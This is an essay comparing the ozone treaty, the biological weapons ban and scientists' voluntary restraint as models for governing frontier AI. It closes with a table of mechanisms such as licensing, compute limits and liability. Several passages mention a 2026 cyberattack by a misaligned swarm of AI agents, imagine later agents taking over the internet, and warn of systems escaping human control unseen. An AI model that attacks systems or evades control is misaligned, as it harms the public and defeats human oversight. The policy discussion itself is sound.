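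Two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, before scientists had established what caused the ozone hole. Aircraft were still measuring chlorine over Antarctica that month. The negotiators therefore acted on a disputed forecast, though they knew that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply.

The following March, three senators asked DuPont to honour its 1975 promise, and its chairman refused. Within three weeks, a scientific panel organised by NASA reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere too, and DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

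### What each part of the treaty did

The treaty required rich countries to freeze their use of CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 20% below that level, and finally to 50% below it in 1998. A company that knew its market would shrink by half had a reason to invest in replacements, and knew that its competitors in other member countries faced the same cuts. In 1990, members agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

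Regular scientific review allowed governments to sign a fairly weak treaty in 1987 and strengthen it as the evidence improved. A panel of scientists reports every three or four years and brings new problems to the members' attention, according to *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting* (2026), a notice from the World Meteorological Organization, the UN's weather agency. If members cannot reach consensus, a large majority can speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list, and the decision binds every member without a new round of ratification.

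Poorer countries that used little of the chemicals got ten extra years to cut their use. The delay let them keep buying cheap refrigerators while companies elsewhere paid to develop the alternatives. China and India still refused to join, because they had done little to cause the problem and expected to need many refrigerators. They joined after 1990, when rich countries set up the Multilateral Fund to pay the extra cost of switching. UN agencies and the World Bank carry out most of the fund's projects, as WMO's *Expanding the Watch* describes.

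Barrett, in *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, argues that these payments moved the problem more than they solved it. Rich countries, which had to be made to cut their own emissions before the fund existed, then had to be made to pay for poor countries' cuts. Getting them to pay is still difficult. In November 2026 the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty, announced $695 million for 2027 to 2029, of which $335 million was unspent money from earlier years. The treaty's own experts had estimated that $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion was needed, according to Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026).

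The treaty also restricted trade with countries that hadn't joined. Members had to stop importing CFCs from these countries in 1990 and stop exporting CFCs to them in 1993. Members also banned imports from them of products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners.

### How the trade restrictions made joining worthwhile

Protecting the ozone layer depends on the sum of all countries' efforts, so each is tempted to leave the work to the others. There is no world government to fine a country that does this, but other countries can refuse to trade with it.

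Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 21 identical countries. Giving up CFCs costs a country 7 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each is 6 worse off if it gives up CFCs, whatever the others do, but each is 14 better off if all 21 give them up than if none do.

Now suppose members and non-members stop trading with each other, and a country loses 1 for each trading partner it gives up. The table shows what one country gets.

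| Other countries that have joined | No restrictions: join | No restrictions: stay out | Trade restrictions: join | Trade restrictions: stay out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0 | −26 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 10 | −6 | 0 |
| 13 | 7 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 10 | 16 | 6 | 0 |
| 20 | 14 | 20 | 14 | 0 |

Without restrictions, a country always does better by 6 if it stays out, but restrictions make joining better once more than 13 of the other 20 countries have joined. This turns the dilemma into an assurance game, in which everyone staying out and everyone joining are both stable outcomes. Barrett similarly describes the treaty's underlying problem as a prisoner's dilemma, but the decision to take part as closer to a coordination game, because every country prefers to join if enough others do.

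In the example, the first country to join would be badly off, at −26. The negotiators therefore delayed the treaty's start until at least 11 countries, together using two-thirds of the world's CFCs, had ratified it. No country had to cut production or give up trade until there was a large bloc to trade with. Enough countries ratified quickly that the treaty came into force on 1 January 1989, and every country has since joined.

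Trade sanctions usually hurt the countries that impose them, so a threat to use them is often a bluff. Barrett thinks the members' threat was credible because of leakage, which happens when some countries cut production and factories elsewhere take over their customers. A government that had made its own manufacturers give up CFCs had good reason to keep out cheap imports from countries that had not done the same.

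Barrett also points out that a sanction that works never has to be used, so its effect is hard to prove. The best evidence comes from Russia, which threatened in the 1990s to miss its deadlines. Other members hinted that they would restrict its trade, and Russia eventually complied. However, foreign donors also paid to close its factories, so the threat of trade restrictions may not be the only reason it complied.

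The restrictions work only if the trade loss is large enough. If each lost partner in the example cost a country only 0.25, staying out would cost it 5 in trade even when everyone else had joined. That is less than the 6 it would save, so the restrictions would fail.

### Would they have stopped anyway?

Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, doubt that the Montreal Protocol achieved much cooperation. They argue that it and other environmental treaties of the period mostly committed countries to what they would have done anyway out of self-interest. The first countries to ratify included the major producers and users of CFCs, as one would expect if the cuts were already in their interest.

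The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave a similar explanation of the American position in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), which compares the ozone treaty with the 1997 Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases. Sunstein used American government estimates for the ozone treaty and an economic model by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto. The sums are in different years' prices, but the contrast is too large for this to matter much.

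| Policy | Benefit to the United States | Cost to the United States | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol with other countries | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | +$3,554 billion |
| The same cuts by the United States alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | +$1,352 billion |
| Kyoto Protocol | $12 billion | $325 billion | −$313 billion |

Most of the projected benefit of the ozone treaty came from preventing deaths from skin cancer, more than five million of them among Americans by 2165. Forecasts that run for nearly two centuries are unreliable, but even if officials had overstated the benefit by a factor of 65, acting alone would still have been worth the cost to the United States. The country expected to lose so much from ozone depletion that restraint was in its interest whatever others did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. The AI developers in the earlier example are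 in the same position once each would lose more than 160 in a catastrophe.

Sunstein's comparison explains very well why the United States pushed for the ozone treaty and never ratified Kyoto, but it explains less about what other countries did. Britain and France, whose companies exported CFCs, resisted deep cuts for most of the negotiations. China and India did not join until the treaty offered them funding. If every country had had as clear an interest in the treaty as the United States, it would not have needed a fund or trade restrictions.

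Arce and Sandler's argument also fits the 50% cut agreed in 1987 better than the later phase-out, which applied to countries where CFC use was still rising.

### What DuPont wanted

A more cynical explanation is that DuPont supported the treaty to sell substitutes. James Maxwell and Forrest Briscoe made this case in *There's Money in the Air* (1997). CFCs brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, and many companies could make them, so profits were modest. The replacements were harder to make and sold for several times the price. DuPont had spent more than its rivals on developing them, so a ban might increase its profits.

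This was probably an important reason for DuPont's change of mind, but the expectation of a ban came before the substitutes that made the ban easy. DuPont cut back its research when it thought governments had lost interest. In 1986 it said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them. No customer would pay more for a new coolant while the old one was still on sale. Alternatives became available only several years after governments began to act, so their existence doesn't show that the ozone problem was simple from the start.

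DuPont also had reason to prefer a treaty to an American law. Environmental campaigners had sued to force the US government to regulate CFCs, and a purely American ban would have let European rivals take DuPont's export markets. In September 1986, an association of American CFC makers and users announced its support for international limits. By then the companies were in something like an assurance game, since DuPont could accept a ban much more easily if its competitors faced one too.

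Stopping production was easier because few companies made CFCs. A government official could fit the heads of the main producers into one meeting room, and inspectors had only a few dozen factories to watch. Regulating the millions of people who owned refrigerators would have been much harder.

Public alarm mattered most at the beginning. Skin cancer was a familiar disease that people feared for themselves and their children, and anyone could help by buying a roll-on deodorant instead of a spray. The American boycott of spray cans reduced the market before any law did. Because of it, American companies had already given up the easiest use of CFCs by the time of the negotiations, while European companies had only cut it back. When newspapers reported in 1987 that Donald Hodel, the interior secretary, preferred hats and sunglasses to a treaty, the ridicule made it harder to oppose a treaty in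 Washington. But alarm alone did not keep up the pressure through the early 1980s, when estimates of the damage were falling.

### The cheats in the foam industry

Manufacturers once used CFC-11 to make insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production of it since 2010, so its concentration in the air should have been falling steadily. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the fall had slowed by about half after 2012. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily account for the change. The team calculated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

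The difference in CFC-11 concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, so the source was in the north. Other gases in the same air suggested it was in eastern Asia. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then approached foam makers in China, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from one South Korean and one Japanese island to trace 40% to 60% of the global increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei.

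China inspected its foam makers and closed illegal plants. Global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, back to roughly their level before the rise. No country imposed trade sanctions. Publicity and the Chinese government's own enforcement were enough, possibly because the offenders were small companies that the government had no interest in protecting.

The affair was mostly the success it is often described as, but the cheating went on for about five years before anyone reported it. Researchers never located the source of the remaining 40% to 60%, partly because large regions have no monitoring stations. These gaps may be getting worse. *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (Arete News, 2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the recovery is disappearing. At their November 2026 meeting, members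 of the Montreal Protocol discussed new monitoring stations and tougher measures against illegal trade, but agreed on neither. They also considered HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas, because the amount in the air still does not match the emissions that countries report.

The treaty permits some of the damage because it exempts chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. Its drafters assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that this use would decline. Instead, the use grew by 163% between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6% escapes, according to research published in *Nature Communications* and reported in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). At current rates, these leaks could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years. The treaty's members postponed a decision on the exemption in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that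 follows environmental negotiations.

### Is the ozone layer recovering?

According to the Ozone Secretariat, countries have phased out 99.5% of the ozone-depleting substances that the treaty controls. The chemicals already in the air take a long time to disappear. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that their level in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen about a third of the way from its peak around 2000 to the level before the hole appeared.

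The UN's 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept their current policies. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades, with a maximum ozone loss more than 25% below the average for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring and covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at its peak. NOAA attributed its size to an unusually strong ring of cold winds around Antarctica. Scientists estimated that it would have been up to 3.5 million square kilometres larger if the air had contained as much chlorine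 and bromine as in 2000, and they still expect a recovery later this century.

Manufacturers first replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less harm to ozone, and then with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but are very powerful greenhouse gases. Members added HFCs to the treaty in 2016. According to the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026), the 2022 assessment estimated that this would avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. Adding a chemical to a treaty that already had a timetable, a fund and every country as a member was much easier than negotiating a new treaty would have been.

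### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI also has few producers, and they depend on inputs that governments can identify, especially advanced chips. An agreement could start small, as the ozone treaty did, and take effect only once countries with most of the world's computing power had joined. In practice, both the United States and China would have to join.

Trade restrictions might also work for AI. Members could refuse to sell chips to countries outside the agreement or to buy AI services from them. Leakage would help make the threat credible, because a government that had slowed its own companies would not want foreign ones to take their customers. Members could not easily ban everything that companies outside the agreement had designed with the help of AI. The ozone treaty faced the same difficulty with goods such as electronics, which were cleaned with CFCs but did not contain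 them. Its members threatened to ban these goods but never did, and Barrett notes that a ban proved unnecessary. A ban might be necessary with AI, because much of the benefit would come from what people made with it.

Companies have far more to gain from frontier AI than they did from CFCs. DuPont could give up CFCs and lose only 2% of its revenue, whereas frontier AI is nearly the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic. Barrett observes that cooperation is often hardest when there is most to gain from it, because only severe penalties will stop countries from free riding and severe penalties are rarely credible. If countries expect AI to transform their economies, a trade ban may be too weak to keep any of them in an agreement, like the one that imposed a loss of only 0.25 per partner.

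A safe substitute would change this, but there is no clear candidate. A refrigerator works about as well with a different coolant, but a company that wants the most capable AI system will not be satisfied with a less capable one. DuPont's substitutes were not ready in 1986 either, and firm limits on dangerous AI systems might lead developers to find safer designs that do the same work. However, chemists already had a good idea of which compounds to try in place of CFCs.

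AI's military value is another obstacle. Armed forces used halons, a related group of chemicals, to put out fires in tanks and aircraft, but no government thought that giving them up would let a rival dominate the world. Some governments do think this about AI. America's own cost-benefit estimates favoured acting alone on ozone, but these governments' estimates are unlikely to do so on AI unless they come to see losing control of it as both likely and much worse than falling behind.

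People also had time to react to ozone loss. Scientists measured a 40% loss over Antarctica while most of the ozone layer was still intact, and they could have detected each further loss. AI may give some warning, as with the cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents in 2026, but nobody can measure how close such an incident came to a catastrophe. A system that escaped human control might do no visible damage until people could no longer stop it.

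Cheating on an AI agreement would also be harder to detect. The foam makers in Shandong could hide their purchases from inspectors, but the gas they released could still be measured on an island in South Korea. Training a forbidden AI system would not release a gas that neighbouring countries could measure.

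## What did the ban on biological weapons achieve without inspections?

In 1972, governments agreed to ban biological weapons, which are germs or toxins prepared for hostile use, with no inspectors to check on one another. A laboratory that develops these weapons may look like a vaccine factory from outside and, unlike a factory that uses banned CFCs, need not release anything that other countries can measure. The ban depends on every country able to make the weapons choosing not to.

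The older Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned only the use of biological and chemical weapons in war. Countries could still own them (Meselson, Kaplan and Mokulsky, 1991, *Verification of Biological and Toxin Weapons Disarmament*), and several built up programmes during the Second World War.

### Why the United States stopped first

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defensive work, such as vaccines. In *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (Nixon, 1969), he said the decision came out of a National Security Council meeting the week before. He did not make it conditional on the Soviet Union doing the same.

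In public, Nixon stressed that germ warfare could have huge and uncontrollable effects, including epidemics. His advisers also doubted that the weapons were much use, because germs act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the side that releases them. The United States could already threaten nuclear retaliation, and Nixon's speechwriter William Safire later recalled him saying that he would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

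The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who advised the government, argued that American research was pioneering a cheap weapon that other countries could copy. The United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads, so it had little to gain from showing poorer countries how to kill on a similar scale. The decision also made political sense, because the army's chemical and biological programmes had become unpopular after a nerve gas test in Utah apparently killed thousands of sheep in 1968.

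The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep some ability to retaliate in kind against a biological attack, and large field trials in the 1960s had encouraged supporters of the programme. Nixon therefore gave up weapons that might have had military value, but the United States could manage without them. He judged that stopping was in the country's interest whatever the Soviet Union did.

### A ban that turns on purpose

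Britain, which had already ended its own programme, proposed a treaty against biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union at first wanted to deal with chemical weapons at the same time but changed its position in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Nearly 190 countries have joined.

The treaty's members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins of types and in quantities that have no peaceful or protective justification. They also give up equipment designed to deliver such agents for hostile purposes, and they may not help anyone else get the weapons. The treaty does not list forbidden germs, because vaccine makers and hospitals need to grow dangerous ones. The same culture may therefore be legal or illegal depending on what its owners intend to do with it.

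According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), American and Soviet negotiators removed two provisions from the British draft of the treaty. One would have banned research as well as development, and the other would have allowed on-site verification. The Soviet Union would not accept inspections, and Britain and the United States thought a treaty without inspections was better than one without the Soviet Union. Ward (2004) describes the result as self-policing. A member that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the suspect may have a veto.

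The EU Non-Proliferation Consortium's *Verifying and Demonstrating Compliance with the BTWC* (2016) recounts that France originally refused to join the convention because it lacked verification. Sweden had criticised the same gap during the negotiations. The United States had less reason to worry. The more a country would lose if the other side broke an unverified promise, the more trust it needs before relying on that promise.

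How sure a country must be of its rival's honesty before it keeps the ban depends on how much it would lose if only the rival cheated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that keeping the ban leaves a country 4 points better off than cheating if its rival is honest, and 1 point worse off if the rival cheats. The country should then keep the ban if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the rival is honest. If the weapon would let a cheating rival dominate, so that the loss is 36 points instead of 1, the country needs to be more than 90% sure. The United States had nuclear weapons to fall back on, so American officials could think of their country as facing the smaller loss.

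### The Soviet violation

At the end of 1971, as the treaty was taking shape, the Soviet leadership approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme. Leitenberg reports that the programme came to include 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large military test site. At least seven or eight factories were ready to begin mass production if war with the United States seemed near. Much of the work took place in civilian institutes. *Bioweapons from Russia*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, lists the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian drug organisation, among the programme's covers.

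In April 1979, anthrax broke out in the city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed meat from infected animals. American officials suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city and accused the Soviet Union of it in 1980. The Soviet government repeated its explanation for more than a decade, and in 1988 sent doctors to present it to scientists in the United States. Some of those scientists, including Meselson, found it plausible. After President Boris Yeltsin conceded in 1992 that the military had been responsible, Meselson and colleagues investigated in the city. They found that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory, which infected meat could not explain.

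The outbreak had raised suspicions but not confirmed them. Western governments learned how large the programme was only when senior scientists defected, the first in October 1989. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government about it as many as fifteen times. Politburo papers show that Mikhail Gorbachev knew of the programme while he denied it. His successor, Yeltsin, admitted in 1992 that it had existed and promised to abolish it, but he left the officials who had run it in their jobs.

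In September 1992, Russia agreed to let American and British experts visit its military biological facilities. Talks on how to arrange the visits dragged on until 1996 and then stopped. Three military laboratories were still closed to outsiders when Leitenberg wrote in 2014. By then, Russian officials had gone back to denying that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme, according to *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a note from the Federation of American Scientists. Aid worked better than diplomacy at the civilian sites, where American and European donors paid for conversion to peaceful work and got access to check it.

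Nobody has fully explained why the Soviet leaders broke the ban. One American operation may have made trust harder. From 1965 to mid-1971, the FBI and the US Army fed the Soviet Union false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's announcement, a double agent told the Soviets that a secret offensive programme was continuing. Leitenberg interviewed former Soviet officials and concluded that the operation did not affect the Soviet leaders' decision. Even so, there were no inspections that could have corrected a Soviet official who believed the false reports.

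### Why cheating was hard to prove

A weapons programme can use the same buildings, equipment and training as a vaccine programme. Defensive research makes a weapons programme even harder to identify, because scientists who want to protect soldiers from a germ have to work with it. An inspector who finds a dangerous culture still has to determine what it is for.

Suppose inspectors visit 1,000 laboratories and factories, 5 of which are secretly working on weapons. The inspectors raise the alarm at 4 of those 5, but also at 5% of the innocent sites, where something looks odd. That makes about 50 false alarms and 4 true ones, so any given alarm has only about a 7% chance of being right. These numbers are invented too, and good inspectors could follow up their first suspicions. But each extra visit would show them more of a drug company's trade secrets or a country's defences, and 50 innocent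 owners would have reason to complain.

### The talks that failed in 2001

The discovery of an Iraqi weapons programme after the 1991 Gulf War, and revelations about the Soviet one, renewed interest in verification. A group of government experts assessed 21 possible measures and reported in 1993 that combinations of them would strengthen the treaty. Negotiations on a legally binding protocol began in 1995. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) describes how the negotiations ended. Borrie and Lennane took part in them as diplomats for New Zealand and Australia.

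After six years the draft still had more than a thousand disputed passages in square brackets. The chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, wrote a compromise text. In July 2001 the United States rejected his text, saying it would not work. Whitby and Dando (2001) noted in *The biomedical community and the biological and toxin weapons convention* that no other country at the talks had rejected it. Revill and colleagues add that several other major powers partly shared the American concerns, and that countries such as China, Iran and Pakistan wanted to return to the older draft.

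American officials may have been right that the protocol would have missed a determined cheat, but they also opposed it because they wanted to keep defensive research secret and because the drug and biotechnology industries feared that inspectors would steal commercial information. The chemical industry had accepted inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Nikita Smidovich, a former UN weapons inspector whom Revill and colleagues quote, thought that chemical companies felt some "historical guilt" about their part in chemical warfare and that biological companies felt none.

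Drug companies objected only to letting inspectors in. The protocol would not have required them to give up any products, yet their objection helped defeat it after six years of work.

### Where the talks stand in 2026

In September 2025 President Donald Trump told the United Nations that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the treaty by "pioneering an AI verification system" (Fluegel 2025, Carnegie Endowment). The United States had opposed verification for more than two decades. The Trench, a specialist site, thought little of the idea, judging by the title of its piece, *A very thin gruel, indeed*.

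Members of the treaty set up a working group in 2022 to strengthen it, with verification among its seven subjects. The group met for a week in August 2026. According to CBW Events' daily account from Geneva, *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), delegates had agreed, formally or informally, to 93.5% of the draft report. That figure overstates how close they were to success, because every country has to accept the whole document, and if one refuses, none of them is bound by the parts it has already approved. On the first day, several delegations objected to wording they had accepted in private.

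The remaining disagreements are mostly old. American delegates questioned the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals to sell them biological equipment, and exporting countries want to keep the right to refuse. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, doubted in *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) whether the August progress was enough to finish on time. Even complete success would not create inspections. The draft would set up permanent bodies for scientific advice and peaceful cooperation, and another working group to continue discussing verification.

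The last session opened on 7 December 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, told delegates that AI was making biological weapons easier to obtain and that the treaty still had no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Any agreement the group reaches will go to a conference of all members in 2027.

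### Did the ban do anything?

CBW Events gives the treaty a major part of the credit for keeping biological weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. Guterres made a similar claim. A sceptic would answer that governments gave up only what they did not value, and the dates when known programmes ended support that view. The dates in the first four rows come from NTI.

| Country | When its programme ended | What ended it |
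|---|---|---|
| Germany and Japan | 1945 | Defeat in war |
| Britain, Canada and France | 1950s | Their own decision |
| United States | 1969 | Its own decision |
| Soviet Union | 1992, officially | Defectors, foreign pressure and the Soviet collapse |
| Iraq | From 1991 | Defeat in war, then UN inspectors |
| South Africa | 1990s | The end of apartheid |

The treaty did not by itself end any programme in the table. Germany, Japan, Britain, Canada and France had stopped theirs by the end of the 1950s, and Nixon decided to end the American programme more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. The Soviet Union and South Africa ran programmes while they were members.

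The case for the ban therefore has to rest on programmes that never began, which are much harder to count. Dozens of countries now have the biologists and factories to make biological weapons, but governments seriously suspect only a few of trying. Those that do try keep it secret. Most nuclear-armed states openly rely on their weapons for deterrence, but no government claims to have a biological arsenal. Secrecy makes the weapons less useful, because a weapon cannot deter an enemy who doesn't know about it. So although the ban failed to prevent the Soviet programme, it made the programme less useful to the Soviet Union.

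The treaty also gave other governments grounds to object. When the American and British leaders confronted Gorbachev, they could accuse him of breaking a promise. Without the treaty, any country would have been free to own biological weapons.

None of this shows how many countries would have built biological weapons without a ban. The military drawbacks that persuaded Nixon would have put off others too. I suspect shame mattered most to governments that saw only a little use in the weapons, since a small penalty is enough to change a close decision. Shame did not stop the Soviet Union, which wanted the weapons enough to lie about them for two decades.

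### Scientists who held back

Biologists have twice restrained their own field without waiting for a treaty. In 1971, Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University, alarmed her instructor on a summer course by describing a plan to put genes from an animal tumour virus into a common gut bacterium. Berg later wrote in *Nature* that his laboratory put the work off because several scientists feared the bacteria might escape and cause cancer in people.

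In July 1974, Berg and other leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to suspend this kind of research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could assess the hazards. Many scientists protested, but all of them observed the moratorium, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In February 1975, about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and agreed that work should resume under strict safety guidelines.

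The scientists had paused for about seven months and always expected to start again. Hurlbut (2025) argues in *Taking responsibility* that the meeting's legacy lies more in the idea that scientists should govern themselves than in its rules. Other critics complain that the participants treated the danger as a technical matter and left out people who might have had to live with the results.

The second case concerns mirror bacteria, which do not exist. Many of the molecules of life can be left- or right-handed, like gloves, and all known organisms use the same version of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such organisms might get past many of the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that someone could build one within 10 to 30 years. Two of the 38 wrote in Think Global Health that some of the group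 had spent years working towards that goal. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that the scientists believe nobody is now trying to make mirror bacteria.

Others have since taken up the call. A UNESCO ethics committee recommended a moratorium, and two funders, the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation and Renaissance Philanthropy, said they would not pay for work aimed at creating mirror organisms (ECOticias reports both). Carnegie Endowment (2025) proposes an international code of conduct and voluntary pledges, which might lead to firmer government rules. This restraint has not yet been seriously tested, because nobody can build a mirror cell yet, but that may change. In March 2026, a UN scientific board found that "the ability to develop [mirror life] is growing" (quoted in BBC Science Focus).

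### Why it was easier before the money came

A biologist who gave up work on mirror bacteria in 2024 lost a research project. Nobody had customers, factories or shareholders to consider, and related work with more obvious uses, such as making drugs from mirror-image molecules, could continue. Before an industry exists, the gain from racing is mostly scientific credit. In the five-developer example, each developer holds back once its gain from racing falls below its share of the risk it adds.

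People already expected to make money from recombinant DNA at the time of Asilomar, which complicates the case. Yi (2025), in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*, notes that another Stanford student had proposed using bacteria to make human hormones in 1969. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and Genentech was founded in 1976 to exploit it. Several teams were soon racing to copy the gene for insulin, and one at the University of California, San Francisco broke the new safety rules in the process. Stanford had argued that a patent would help it enforce the rules, but Yi finds little sign that it did. Scientists accepted a short pause despite the prospect of profit, but the race for a product soon put pressure on the rules that followed.

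Restraint can also fail when no profits are at stake. In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard asked colleagues to keep quiet about experiments on nuclear chain reactions, in case Germany used them to build a bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris published its results anyway. Nobody was selling nuclear power at the time, but scientific rivalry was enough to defeat the request. Once war came, several governments wanted the bomb for themselves.

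### What carries over to frontier AI

Frontier AI developers have gone well past the stage at which the biologists stopped, and they have products on sale and investors to repay. Superintelligence has not been built, though, so a call to prohibit it resembles the call against mirror life. But an AI company may reach superintelligence by improving something it already sells, and no company reaches mirror bacteria that way. Biologists can keep the useful molecules without making the dangerous organism, while AI researchers have not found an equally clear place to stop.

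Nixon's reasons for giving up biological weapons are mostly reasons against restraint when applied to AI. The United States could do without biological weapons, and they would have helped weaker countries catch up. The most capable AI systems are expensive, and a government that leads in them may expect to increase its lead. If it also thinks that a rival who cheated could dominate the world, it is in the same position as the country that needed to be more than 90% sure of its rival's honesty, and an unverified promise would rarely be enough.

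A ban based on purpose would also miss much of the danger from AI. Someone who makes a biological weapon means to harm people, but a company that built an AI system to write software could lose control of it without breaking any rule against hostile intent. Shame is also a weaker restraint on AI, because most people are disgusted by the deliberate spread of disease but not by a program that helps them with their work.

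In one respect, AI should be easier to police than biological weapons. The Soviet Union could hide weapons research in ordinary-looking institutes, but training a frontier AI system takes enormous numbers of specialised chips and as much electricity as a small city. Satellite images can show the buildings, but not whether the chips inside are training a forbidden system or answering customers' questions. Inspectors would at least know where to go, though they would probably face the same objections about trade secrets as in 2001.

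Insiders may also reveal violations. Scientists who defected revealed far more about the Soviet programme than outside observers had worked out, and AI employees can speak to a journalist without fleeing their country. But the first senior scientist to defect from the Soviet programme did so more than fourteen years after the treaty took effect, and an AI developer that broke an agreement might need only a few months of secrecy.

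## Which ways of coordinating fit frontier AI?

The ozone treaty changed what countries could gain by carrying on as before. The ban on biological weapons gave nobody the power to inspect a country suspected of cheating. A plan to restrain frontier AI should therefore reduce what a developer gains by racing and let others check that the developer is complying. It should also cover everyone who could cause a catastrophe and still work if one of them defects. This last requirement matters most if a single developer racing ahead would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

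The table gives rough verdicts on nine mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Does it change the gain from racing? | Can others check compliance? | Does it cover everyone who could cause the harm? | Does it survive one defector? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared funding of safety research | No | Yes, if the results are public | Anyone can use the results, but nobody has to | The research does, but its use may not |
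| Liability and insurance | Yes for ordinary harm, little for extinction | Mostly after the harm | Only firms that courts can reach | Partly, since the others still face lawsuits |
| Licensing | Yes, if penalties are large enough | Yes, with inspectors | Only within one country | Not if the defector is abroad |
| Commitments conditional on others' restraint | No, but they reduce the fear of being alone | Only with outside help | Only those who sign | No |
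| Capability limits | Only with a penalty | With difficulty | Only those who agree | No |
| Limits on computing power | Yes, if someone enforces them | Fairly well at present | Only where inspectors can find the chips | For a few years at most |
| Chip export controls | Yes for buyers, not for the seller's own firms | Partly, because of smuggling | Countries that need foreign chips | Yes, unless the defector makes chips |
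| Evaluators inside companies | No | Yes, within limits the company sets | Only companies that admit them | No |
| International prohibition | Yes | Fairly well at first | Yes, if the United States and China enforce it | Only if others stop the defector |

No mechanism passes all four tests, so a workable agreement would have to combine several.

### Making developers pay for the danger

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes, which should give it a reason to be careful. In the earlier example, where a release earns $1 billion but has an expected cost to the world of $10 billion, a company that had to pay for all the damage would not go ahead. But nobody would be left to sue after an extinction, and even after a smaller disaster a company cannot pay more than it has. If it is worth $500 billion, a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything is an expected loss of only $500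 million, half of what it would earn from the release.

Governments could require developers to buy insurance. An insurer would charge careless companies more before anything went wrong, and might send its own inspectors. But no insurer could pay out $10 trillion either, and it would have few past losses on which to base its prices.

Lawsuits also do little about near misses. Amodei observed that the attack by OpenAI's agents in 2026 hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but similarly misaligned swarm of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A court would award damages for the harm the 2026 attack did, which was a tiny fraction of the harm Amodei feared from the next one.

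Amodei wants liability as well as regulation, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing that it had obeyed the rules. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that companies should be responsible for harm when they "fail to exercise reasonable care". That standard could be weak in a race. If courts judge what is reasonable by what other developers do, each company that takes less care makes it easier for the next to do the same.

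Licensing acts earlier, by requiring permission before a company trains or releases a powerful system. In June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). A company that fails such a test could lose the whole gain from its new model. In the five-developer example where risks add up, any penalty above 3 stops the race.

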